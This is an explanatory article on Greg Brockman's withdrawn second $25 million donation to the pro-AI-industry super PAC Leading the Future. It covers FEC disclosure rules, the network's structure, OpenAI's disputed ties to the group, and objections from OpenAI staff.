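# Greg Brockman's withdrawn second $25 million donation to the super PAC Leading the Future

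## Super PACs, Leading the Future and Greg Brockman

In June 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told the company's staff that he and his wife Anna had no plans to give more money to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates favourable to the AI industry. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, of which they had paid $25 million. The decision became public on September 30, when The New York Times reported Brockman's message (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

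### What a super PAC may do

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that oversees money in federal elections. The FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* describes them as committees that exist to make independent expenditures, which is spending that urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* adds that nobody may make these expenditures in concert with the candidate, the campaign or a political party, or at their request. For example, a super PAC may buy a television advert urging people to vote against a named candidate, but not at the request of that candidate's opponent.

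Corporations, unions, and individuals who are US citizens or green card holders may give a super PAC any amount, according to the law-firm guide in Political Law Briefing (2026). But a super PAC may not contribute to federal candidates, party committees, or the ordinary PACs that fund them.

The present scale of this spending goes back to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Since then, corporations and very rich individuals have been a major and growing source of election money, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center is an advocate on this issue. It wants the Court's framework overturned, and it wants regulators to enforce the requirement underlying that framework, that the spending actually be independent of the candidates.

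Super PACs must name their donors. The FEC's form has spaces for each sizeable donor's name, address, employer and occupation, and for the date and amount of the gift. In an election year, a committee on the quarterly schedule reports in April, July and October and at the end of January, with extra reports around election day. In other years it files only a mid-year and a year-end report, so a donation can take months to appear. Leading the Future received the Brockmans' money on September 12, 2025, and disclosed it four and a half months later in its first report, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* filed on January 30, 2026. Committees disclose spending on adverts much faster, because they report independent expenditures separately, within 24 or 48 hours. Lead Left PAC (2026), an unrelated committee, reported its mailings and media buys this way in May 2026.

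These reports list contributions only after the money has arrived, so unpaid pledges do not appear in them.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named for the section of the tax code that covers social-welfare organisations, has looser disclosure rules than a super PAC. It may do some political work and generally need not say who funds it, which is why critics call its spending "dark money". It can also give to a super PAC, whose report then names the nonprofit but usually not the nonprofit's donors. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, a nonprofit called Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

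### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future went public in the last week of August 2025; SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) is dated August 25. According to the launch press release, available in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the super PAC already had funding commitments of more than $100 million. The release named as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The super PAC planned to start operating in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand across the country during 2026.

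Two political strategists run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republican campaigns. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Vlasto has also been a spokesman since 2023 for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, as Moore noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025). Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, was among those who advised on setting up the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

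"Leading the Future" is the name of both the whole network and its central committee, which mainly collects large donations and passes them to two other super PACs. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Each received $5 million in December 2025, another $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million more in the second quarter. These two PACs buy the adverts, and the central committee listed no independent expenditures in its 2025 report. By November 2026 Think Big had spent $18.5 million and American Mission $16.3 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election money. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, started advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres, and had spent $2.5 million.

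The network has an arm for each party, so it can support friendly candidates on both sides without asking voters to trust a committee tied to the other party. Citation Needed also objects that the layers obscure where the money comes from. This is only partly true of the super PACs, since Think Big has to name Leading the Future as its donor, and Leading the Future has to name the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. A reader can trace the money by checking both groups' reports.

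The objection is stronger against Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which does not disclose its donors. It runs adverts about AI policy aimed at Congress and state legislatures. When it started, a person familiar with its plans said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Leading the Future's report for 2025 lists one donation to the nonprofit, of $500,000. If the nonprofit spent as much as it planned, most of the money probably came from donors the public cannot identify.

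### One national rulebook

According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI and federal preemption, meaning a single national set of rules that overrides state laws on the same subject.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. If Congress passed an AI safety statute that barred states from adding their own requirements, New York could no longer enforce the parts of the RAISE Act that the federal statute covered. AI companies would answer only to the federal rules, and how well those rules protected people would depend on what Congress had put in them. Bores ran for Congress in 2026, and Leading the Future spent more against him than on any other candidate.

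A federal law can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The dispute is about ceilings. The industry argues that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage, as Stan explained in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and build "a patchwork of regulation", as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). A commentary in Fortune (2026) countered that the feared patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are already, in effect, setting a national standard.

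In 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the House passed a budget bill with a blunter form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the moratorium, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. Republicans later revived the idea, and President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to Gizmodo. In August 2026 lawmakers were still fighting over whether states should keep the power to pass AI laws.

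Leading the Future does not describe itself as an opponent of regulation. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulating, and Vlasto promised "a strong and smart national regulatory framework", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The endorsements suggest that a candidate can favour rules for AI and still win the network's support, provided the rules are federal. It is less clear from them how strict those rules would be. Other people, not the network, call the policy "light", but the word fits the network's promise in its press release to oppose measures "unduly constraining or delaying AI development".

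### The rival network

Public First, a second network of super PACs, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future's influence, as Sledge wrote in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). It supports stronger AI safeguards, and much of its money comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main competitor. Its structure is similar to Leading the Future's, but it centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action. This 501(c)(4) has ties to three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

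Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in the first half of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that committee more than $2 million. Sledge reported that Anthropic stipulated its donation could not go to elections, while the personal gifts went directly to a committee that exists to spend on them. Public First Action still sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in a single quarter. If it respected Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name.

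At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them. Part of the gap was due to Jobs and Democracy PAC's heavy recent spending in support of Bores in New York, but Axios judged the safety groups to be far behind the industry in fundraising. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC on the same side, had nearly $400,000. Some OpenAI employees announced in July that they were putting together over $200,000 for it, according to Stan.

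### The donors, and Brockman among them

The launch press release spoke of a coalition of leading AI companies. Leading the Future's reports for 2025 and for the first quarter of 2026, both on file with the FEC, show a much narrower base:

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | A16Z Capital Management LLC | $25 million |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million |
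| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12.5 million |
| February 11, 2026 | A16Z Capital Management LLC | $25 million |

Those contributions add up to $75.1 million, the same as Citation Needed's total for the central committee in November 2026, so no other large contribution seems to have come in after February. One venture capital firm and one married couple gave nearly all of the money, and the only AI company to give in its own name gave $100,000.

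Leading the Future's largest donor, according to its filings, is A16Z Capital Management LLC, which belongs to the firm Andreessen Horowitz and made two $25 million contributions. The committee attributed half of each contribution to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders. Some press accounts say the firm gave $50 million and others say the founders gave $25 million each, but both refer to the same $50 million.

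The network's own totals are much higher than those in these reports. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money raised by Build American AI or state-level committees, which the central committee's receipts do not include, and some may have been pledges not yet paid. The $100 million announced at launch is easier to explain. If Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had each committed $50 million at the start, their pledges and Perplexity's gift would total $100.1 million. The press release gave no breakdown, so the match could be a coincidence.

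Brockman co-founded OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022. He was its chairman and chief technology officer in 2019 and is now its president, while Sam Altman is chief executive. Leading the Future's report lists OpenAI as his employer, as the form requires, but the contribution is in his own name. OpenAI says that it has never donated to a super PAC and that employees who give to political groups speak only for themselves. The Brockmans' $25 million is a third of what the central committee raised. A second $25 million would have brought their total level with Andreessen Horowitz's.

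## What was pledged, what was paid and what was withdrawn

Leading the Future announced that $50 million was coming from the Brockmans. FEC filings show that they paid $25 million, and Greg Brockman later said he did not plan to pay more. It is much harder to establish what the Brockmans themselves had promised, because most of what outsiders know about it comes from the super PAC. When the Brockmans' decision became public, headlines said that he had dropped a gift, backed out of a donation or pulled his support, without separating what was announced, promised and paid.

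| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million in commitments and names the Brockmans as supporters |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman pay $12.5 million each |
| February 2026 | The super PAC tells The New York Times that the couple's second $25 million will come in the first quarter |
| March 31, 2026 | The first quarter ends without a payment from the Brockmans |
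| June 11, 2026 | Brockman writes to OpenAI staff that he and his wife have no plans to give more |
| June 30, 2026 | The second quarter ends, again without a payment |
| September 30, 2026 | The New York Times reports the message |

### Who promised $50 million

The $50 million figure comes from Leading the Future. Stan wrote that the super PAC had said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also gave the super PAC as the source. A 2026 WIRED article quoted on Ftrain cited an unnamed "person with direct knowledge of the matter" for the Brockmans' pledge of an additional $25 million that year. That person could have worked for the super PAC, so WIRED's report may not be independent confirmation.

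Brockman seems never to have named the sum in public. In late December 2025 he posted on X that he and his wife had started making political contributions, according to Business Insider (2026). The passage it quoted is about why the country needs to work with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" on AI, but gives no amount. In his June message to staff he mentioned what the couple had paid but did not mention a promise to pay more.

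The Brockmans probably did promise the second $25 million. Their first payment was exactly half of the announced total, and in February the super PAC said which quarter the other half would arrive in. Neither Stan nor Yildirim mentions any denial from the Brockmans. Outsiders do not know whether the couple put anything in writing, attached conditions or agreed to a date themselves.

In September 2025, the same month as their $25 million gift to Leading the Future, the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to the WIRED passage on Ftrain. They therefore paid $50 million to super PACs that year, half of it to Leading the Future. The "second $25 million" in the autumn headlines is the payment to Leading the Future that they never made, not the gift to MAGA Inc.

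### Checking a pledge against the filings

When Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, its central committee had received $25.1 million from Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity, about a quarter of the commitments it advertised. The Brockmans' first payment arrived 18 days later. Publicising pledges before they are paid is not improper, and a new group has good reason to do it, since a large total may deter opponents before the group spends anything. An announced total can therefore include money that never arrives.

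Readers can check such an announcement against the FEC's public records. The FEC's pages for individual committees, such as *REBELLION PAC*, link to a search for contributions from specific people. Leading the Future, whose committee number is C00916114, lists contributions in Schedule A of its reports.

Leading the Future's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists one contribution, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on February 11. The super PAC's only other income was $225,222 in bank interest. The report does not list the Brockmans' money, which the super PAC said was due that quarter.

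These records are easy to misread. A search for Greg Brockman turns up only half of the couple's gift, because the other $12.5 million is under Anna Brockman's name. Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million contribution takes up three entries, one for the firm and one for each founder's share, so adding them all up gives $50 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the committee's total at $75.54 million, while Citation Needed puts it at $75.1 million. The difference seems to be bank interest.

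NOTUS reported that the super PAC named the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among its main donors for 2025, but neither man is on the central committee's donor list. Conway's $500,000 went to Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, and appears in that committee's report. Lonsdale may have given through a company or to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, or he may not have paid. A name missing from a committee's donor list (Schedule A) therefore proves only that the donor did not give to that committee in that period. If the Brockmans had sent money to Build American AI, it would not appear in the FEC reports.

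Schedule A covers only money received. The form also has a line for debts owed to the committee, which a committee that regarded a pledge as a debt might be expected to use, but Leading the Future entered $0.00 there for the first quarter of 2026. Anyone who knew about the $50 million pledge could have noticed in mid-April that half of it had not arrived. The filings alone showed one donation from the couple, in September 2025, and no sign that they had ever meant to give again.

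### Whether the Brockmans had to pay

The Brockmans were probably not legally obliged to pay the second $25 million. American courts do not generally enforce a bare promise to make a gift, since the donor gets nothing in exchange. They can make an exception when the recipient has relied on the promise and been harmed as a result, for example by signing contracts it can no longer afford. Leading the Future would have had trouble arguing this, because it ended March with $51.1 million in the bank.

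Neither Stan nor Yildirim mentions a written agreement or any demand for the money. A group that depends on a few very rich donors would also have little to gain from suing one of them.

### The message of June 11

Brockman told OpenAI's staff about his plans in a Slack message. According to Stan, he wrote it ten days after OpenAI published a blog post distancing itself from the super PAC. The message was part of a longer exchange with employees, and only a few of its sentences concern the money.

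In those sentences Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Yildirim also quoted a sentence that Stan left out, in which Brockman said he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". Brockman then wrote that he and his wife had donated $25 million "so far" and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

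The super PAC had expected Brockman's second $25 million by the end of March. Ten weeks after that deadline, he told his colleagues that he did not intend to send it, which rules out the possibility that the payment was merely late.

The words "so far" and "at this time" in the message allow for a later gift, and Brockman did not write that he would never give to the group again. He also did not ask for the first $25 million back. Super PACs can refund contributions, and the FEC's form has a line for refunds, but in November 2026 Citation Needed still credited the couple with the full amount.

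In these sentences, Brockman regrets the effect on OpenAI and the people who work there. He did not write that the super PAC had the wrong aims or that he was sorry to have funded it. He had told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of its spending decisions, but he did not repeat that here. His remark about the ship could mean changing the super PAC's course, changing his own involvement in it, or ending the distraction at OpenAI. Steering the group from within would have required him to keep some connection to it, which fits poorly with Yildirim's description of him as apparently "severing ties".

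If the Brockmans had promised the second $25 million, it is still fair to call it withdrawn. They let the super PAC's deadline pass, and Greg Brockman then told only his employees that no more money was planned. He made no public statement, so voters and candidates could still assume that the other half was coming.

Brockman told staff of his decision on June 11, but he may have made it earlier. The payment was already missing by March 31, before he had to address the argument inside OpenAI. The published sentences are consistent with him either deciding in the spring not to pay or putting off the decision until employees' complaints led him to withdraw.

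### How it became public

The message stayed inside OpenAI for almost sixteen weeks. Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac of The New York Times obtained the text and reported it on September 30. Leading the Future and a representative for the Brockmans declined to comment to the Times, so neither side explained what had become of the pledge or whether the super PAC still expected the money.

Maxwell Zeff and Laura J. Nelson's account of the reversal in The Wall Street Journal, as Stan summarised it, focused more on OpenAI. Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, while Brockman had said he gave in a personal capacity. The May interview, also from the Journal's account, shows that he had reservations about the super PAC at least a few weeks before he wrote to staff.

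Most other outlets reported the decision on October 1 or later, so it is often dated to October. On October 2, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described the Slack exchange around the message.

There is no sign that Brockman changed his mind again before the election on November 3. In late November, Citation Needed's tracker, which draws on FEC data, listed no gift from either of the Brockmans to the network's super PACs after September 12, 2025. A contribution in late October would not have appeared yet, because pre-election reports stop about three weeks before election day and committees disclosed their finances for the final weeks of the campaign only on December 3, the date of the filings described in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026).

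### How much $25 million was

The withdrawn $25 million was half of what the super PAC had said the Brockmans would give. The donation's share of the network's money depends on which total one uses.

| Total | Amount | $25 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments announced at the launch, August 2025 | More than $100 million | Just under 25% |
| Money the network said it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 | More than $140 million | Just under 18% |
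| Money the network's super PACs raised, according to Citation Needed | $80.8 million | 31% |
| Money the central committee raised, according to Citation Needed | $75.1 million | 33% |

The first two totals are the network's own, and they may already include the Brockmans' second $25 million. If the $140 million that Axios reported in April included it, the network had actually received about $115 million. The other two totals count only money received, so their percentages show how much more the super PACs would have had if the Brockmans had given the second $25 million.

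The $80.8 million is the best measure of election spending because it excludes both pledges and Build American AI, which mainly advertises about policy. By that measure, the Brockmans' second gift would have increased the network's election money by nearly a third.

Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June, Axios reported. It would have had $56.5 million if the Brockmans had paid the second $25 million on schedule and the central committee had saved it for the autumn.

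## Whether Brockman's donation was also OpenAI's

OpenAI and the Brockmans both describe the couple's $25 million as a personal gift. Critics of Leading the Future, and at least one person working for its network, have described it as OpenAI's money. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as what OpenAI's political staff did for the group, and partly about what "personal" can mean when the donor is president of the company.

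An executive is ordinarily said to give in a personal capacity if he uses his own money, decides for himself and does not claim to act for his employer. A company gives if the money comes from its accounts. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action was a company gift, while its chief executive's $1 million for Public First PAC was personal. Some cases are less clear. Andreessen Horowitz's contributions came from the company, but Leading the Future credited them to the firm's two founders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc.

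Federal law prohibits making a political contribution in another person's name. A company can openly donate to a super PAC, but it cannot legally reimburse an executive for a donation made in his own name.

### What OpenAI has told staff and the public

OpenAI set out its policy on political money in February 2026, the same week that Anthropic announced its $20 million donation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that they could support whichever candidates they liked, but that the company would not be making donations like Anthropic's anytime soon. In an interview with Gold for CNN's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, Lehane said that OpenAI doesn't give to super PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wants to keep control of its political spending.

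The policy did not stop people from connecting OpenAI with Leading the Future. On May 28, Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding the super PAC and said the money had come from him and his wife, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. On June 1, OpenAI published a post called "Our views on AI policy and political advocacy". Lovely reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed it for employees that day.

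In the post, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that it had no employee-funded PAC, and that it would be open about any change. It said employees could donate to or advise political organisations, but spoke for themselves when they did so. It described the Brockmans' dealings with Leading the Future as personal and said that OpenAI did not direct the group's activities or "have visibility into their operations". Most coverage quoted the sentence "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

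OpenAI's argument has three steps:

1. The Brockmans gave their own money, not the company's.
2. OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor sees how it operates.
3. Leading the Future therefore does not speak for OpenAI or represent its views.

There is good evidence that the money was the Brockmans' own, but the evidence about control is mixed, mainly because of Lehane. OpenAI never appointed the super PAC as its spokesman, but a group can serve a company's interests without being appointed, and critics allege that this one does.

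### The Brockmans' own money

The FEC's records of the gift list OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer. Transformer, which investigated the relationship between OpenAI and the super PAC, did not report that the company had repaid Brockman and his wife or promised to.

Other OpenAI leaders gave far less. Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fundraising committee for the Democratic senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia, according to Gizmodo. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign. If OpenAI had wanted to fund Leading the Future through its executives, it would probably have asked more than one of them.

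The obvious objection is that Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder. His fortune presumably depends heavily on the company's value, so rules that benefit OpenAI also benefit him. His job title was also useful to the super PAC. Almost none of its money came from AI companies, so its claim to be a coalition of AI companies would have looked weak without OpenAI's president among its backers.

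This shows that Brockman had a business interest in the outcome and that Leading the Future gained from his position, but it does not make the money OpenAI's. If it did, every large political gift from a company founder would be a corporate gift.

Lehane, OpenAI's chief political strategist, told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on his political spending, though only "in a very general way", as Transformer noted. Brockman may have ignored the advice, or it may have been trivial, but OpenAI cannot say that its political staff had nothing to do with how its president spent his own money.

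### Lehane's part in starting the group

Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and later ran political campaigns for Airbnb and the crypto industry. In a profile of Lehane, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky wrote that he had helped set up Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, and also had input into the new group.

Other accounts agree that he was involved early. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, reported that he took part in "initial conversations" about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. The other party to the pre-launch talks was Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, according to a Wikipedia summary carried by The Washington Times. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists who run the network.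 Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, because organisations often decline to discuss hiring, but Vlasto had also worked on Fairshake.

OpenAI does not dispute that Lehane was involved at the start, but it is unclear how much he did. A spokeswoman told Transformer that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and was not currently involved. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, called Leading the Future his "brainchild", which goes further than any of the news reports.

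It is also unclear when Lehane stopped advising the super PAC. Lapowsky cited a report by The Information that Lehane "provides informal advice" to it, but by late spring he was telling reporters that he was not involved and wanted to leave it alone. Both statements could have been true when they were made.

Lehane's early role does not contradict the literal wording of the June 1 post, although the Revolving Door Project argued that it seemed to. OpenAI wrote, in the present tense, that it does not direct Leading the Future, which leaves open what its staff did in 2025. The sentence about employees being free to advise political organisations could also cover Lehane. However, the post does not name him, and it mentions that OpenAI's president had given money to the group but not that the company's head of policy had advised on creating it. Transformer's narrower complaint, that the post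 left out important facts, is fairer.

The idea that Lehane was acting privately is also hard to accept, because shaping AI policy is his job at OpenAI. If he discussed industry-friendly policy with his counterpart at Andreessen Horowitz, it would be difficult to say which part was personal. An OpenAI spokesperson nevertheless said on another occasion that the company had "not provided funding or any support to" Leading the Future. That can be right only if advice from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer does not count as support, or counts as his own support rather than the company's.

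### Control after the launch

OpenAI's claim is more plausible for the period since the launch. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Transformer that Vlasto and his co-director Zac Moffatt alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and Lehane told another outlet that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". If they had controlled the super PAC, they would have had less to complain about. But both men spoke after the super PAC had become a problem for OpenAI, and they had good reason to distance themselves from it.

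The claim to have no view into the group's operations is harder to assess. Brockman was one of its largest donors, and large donors usually learn more about a political group's plans than the public does. The claim may be true of OpenAI's policy staff but not of Brockman, its president.

Even if OpenAI had no control over Leading the Future, that would be weak evidence that the donation was not also OpenAI's, because a company can fund a super PAC without directing it. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million and is regarded as a backer, although if Hunt is right, it has no control over the group's decisions either. Lehane gave the loss of control as OpenAI's reason for not donating to super PACs, which implies that a company could donate to one and still not direct it.

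### The dispute over Build American AI

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's account came from Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit. On May 3, 2026, he told Transformer in a text message that "four separate entities" funded him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, which funds his group.

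Transformer published the messages in an article after the June 1 post, along with two denials. Hunt said that neither Leading the Future nor any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with Build American AI". As of June 12, Transformer had not added a correction to the article.

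Public records cannot settle the matter, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors. OpenAI's June 1 post does not settle it either, because its list of what the company had not funded includes super PACs, candidates and campaigns but not 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Lehane had ruled out funding such nonprofits in his February interview, and the spokeswoman's later denial covers Build American AI by name. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* had a heading for both PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations.

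Leamer probably meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI". He described himself as two steps away from the donors, and someone in that position could easily have used the company's name as shorthand for its president. The alternative is that OpenAI donated secretly and two organisations then issued flat denials that a single bank record could disprove. That is possible, but Leamer's messages are the only evidence for it.

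His messages are still awkward for OpenAI, because if the director of the network's own nonprofit thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, outsiders could hardly be expected to distinguish the two. His remark that the funders "have a say" also conflicts with Hunt's statement that Moffatt and Vlasto decide everything, unless he meant only that the funders are listened to.

The denial on behalf of the Brockmans is true only in a limited sense. They did not donate to Build American AI, but some of their money may well have reached it, because Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $500,000 in a year when the Brockmans supplied about half of everything the central committee received. According to Transformer, Lehane's early advice covered the creation of Build American AI as well as the super PACs, which fits poorly with the claim that OpenAI was never "involved with" the nonprofit.

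### Shared investors and shared aims

Critics also point to the ties between OpenAI and Leading the Future's donors. Gold reported that Brockman and several of OpenAI's top investors had together donated more than $100 million to the super PAC. That sum matches the network's announced totals rather than the lower figures in its FEC reports, but the ties are real. They are weak evidence of company control, though, because venture capital firms hold stakes in many AI companies and have their own reasons for wanting light regulation.

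OpenAI's aims were closer to Leading the Future's in 2025 than in June 2026. In 2025, OpenAI supported a moratorium on state AI laws, and Leading the Future and its nonprofit then campaigned for federal preemption. By June 2026, OpenAI was backing state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, while the super PAC was spending millions against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York law. Haworth, the director of The Tech Oversight Project, was still calling OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin" that month.

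Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act despite its campaign against Bores. Transformer noted that both endorsements brought the network closer to OpenAI. They also moved it further from its largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, since another group the firm backs had opposed both measures.

The endorsements could be a sign that OpenAI had influence, but there is a simpler explanation. The Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315 when Build American AI endorsed it, and the RAISE Act was already law. The network gave up little by endorsing them, and doing so may have made it look more reasonable to voters who want AI regulated. Build American AI also criticised the Illinois bill's requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models, and Leading the Future went on funding candidates who opposed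 strict rules, so any influence OpenAI had was limited.

### The effect on OpenAI's name

Whatever the legal position, the public never distinguished between Brockman and OpenAI as donors. The day after the launch, Fortune (2025) introduced Leading the Future as a super PAC backed by "OpenAI President Greg Brockman". Most readers have no reason to ask whether he gave personally or on OpenAI's behalf, and his title is the main reason his donation was news.

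Activists went further and left out Brockman's name. *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's campaign website against the super PAC, attributed the group to "ChatGPT & Palantir" and invited visitors to find out whether ChatGPT had bought their representative. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is named because one of its co-founders, Joe Lonsdale, supports the network. Neither OpenAI nor Palantir appears as a donor in the central committee's reports. QuitGPT also organises a boycott of ChatGPT, so a campaign about Brockman's personal giving was aimed at OpenAI's customers.

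In its June 1 post, OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, the practice of passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, Transformer reported. OpenAI could point out that it had just condemned such tactics, but it still had to answer for a group it said it neither funded nor directed.

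On June 23, Micah Lasher beat Bores in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million on the race, and other groups, including one backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million in support of Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher said he had news for the "two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the seat, according to Fortune (2026). Only Anthropic had given money as a company, but Lasher counted OpenAI as the other one, three weeks after OpenAI published its post and twelve days after Brockman's message to staff.

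## What OpenAI employees said and did

OpenAI employees had been complaining about Leading the Future since at least February 2026, months before Lasher mentioned the company in his victory speech. They argued with managers and warned that OpenAI could lose researchers to Anthropic, and a few gave their own money to the super PAC's opponents.

### Complaints before June

Lehane's February memo to staff was about the company's money, so it did little for employees who objected to Brockman's.

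An unnamed employee told Transformer that staff had been raising concerns with the global affairs team, which Lehane runs. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Lehane, who had advised on setting up the super PAC, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with it. The employee is Transformer's only source for the meeting.

Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI itself had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks after they complained, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. Transformer did not report that the complaints caused the change, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. Still, employees could reasonably conclude that speaking up was worthwhile. OpenAI could change its own position on a bill, but it had no say over what Brockman and his wife did with their money.

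On June 1, OpenAI published a post with the clarification employees had asked for. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and added that "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show the post to congressional staff. This suggests that some people in Congress had mistaken the super PAC's views for OpenAI's, and that employees had found it hard to correct them.

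### The Slack thread

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post on June 1. Employees then argued about the donation on Slack until Brockman's message of June 11. Someone leaked the messages to Lovely, a freelance reporter, who described them in Semafor on October 2.

According to the news site Implicator's summary of the Semafor article, employees objected that the donation was damaging OpenAI's reputation and driving its researchers to Anthropic, and that it conflicted with the company's stated aims. The summary paraphrases the employees' posts and does not give the number of staff who agreed with them.

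The thread is probably genuine. The New York Times had published part of Brockman's message two days earlier, although both outlets may have had the same source. But the leak may be selective, since whoever passed on the messages presumably wanted the public to hear the objections. Employees who agreed with Brockman, or did not care, also had less reason to post.

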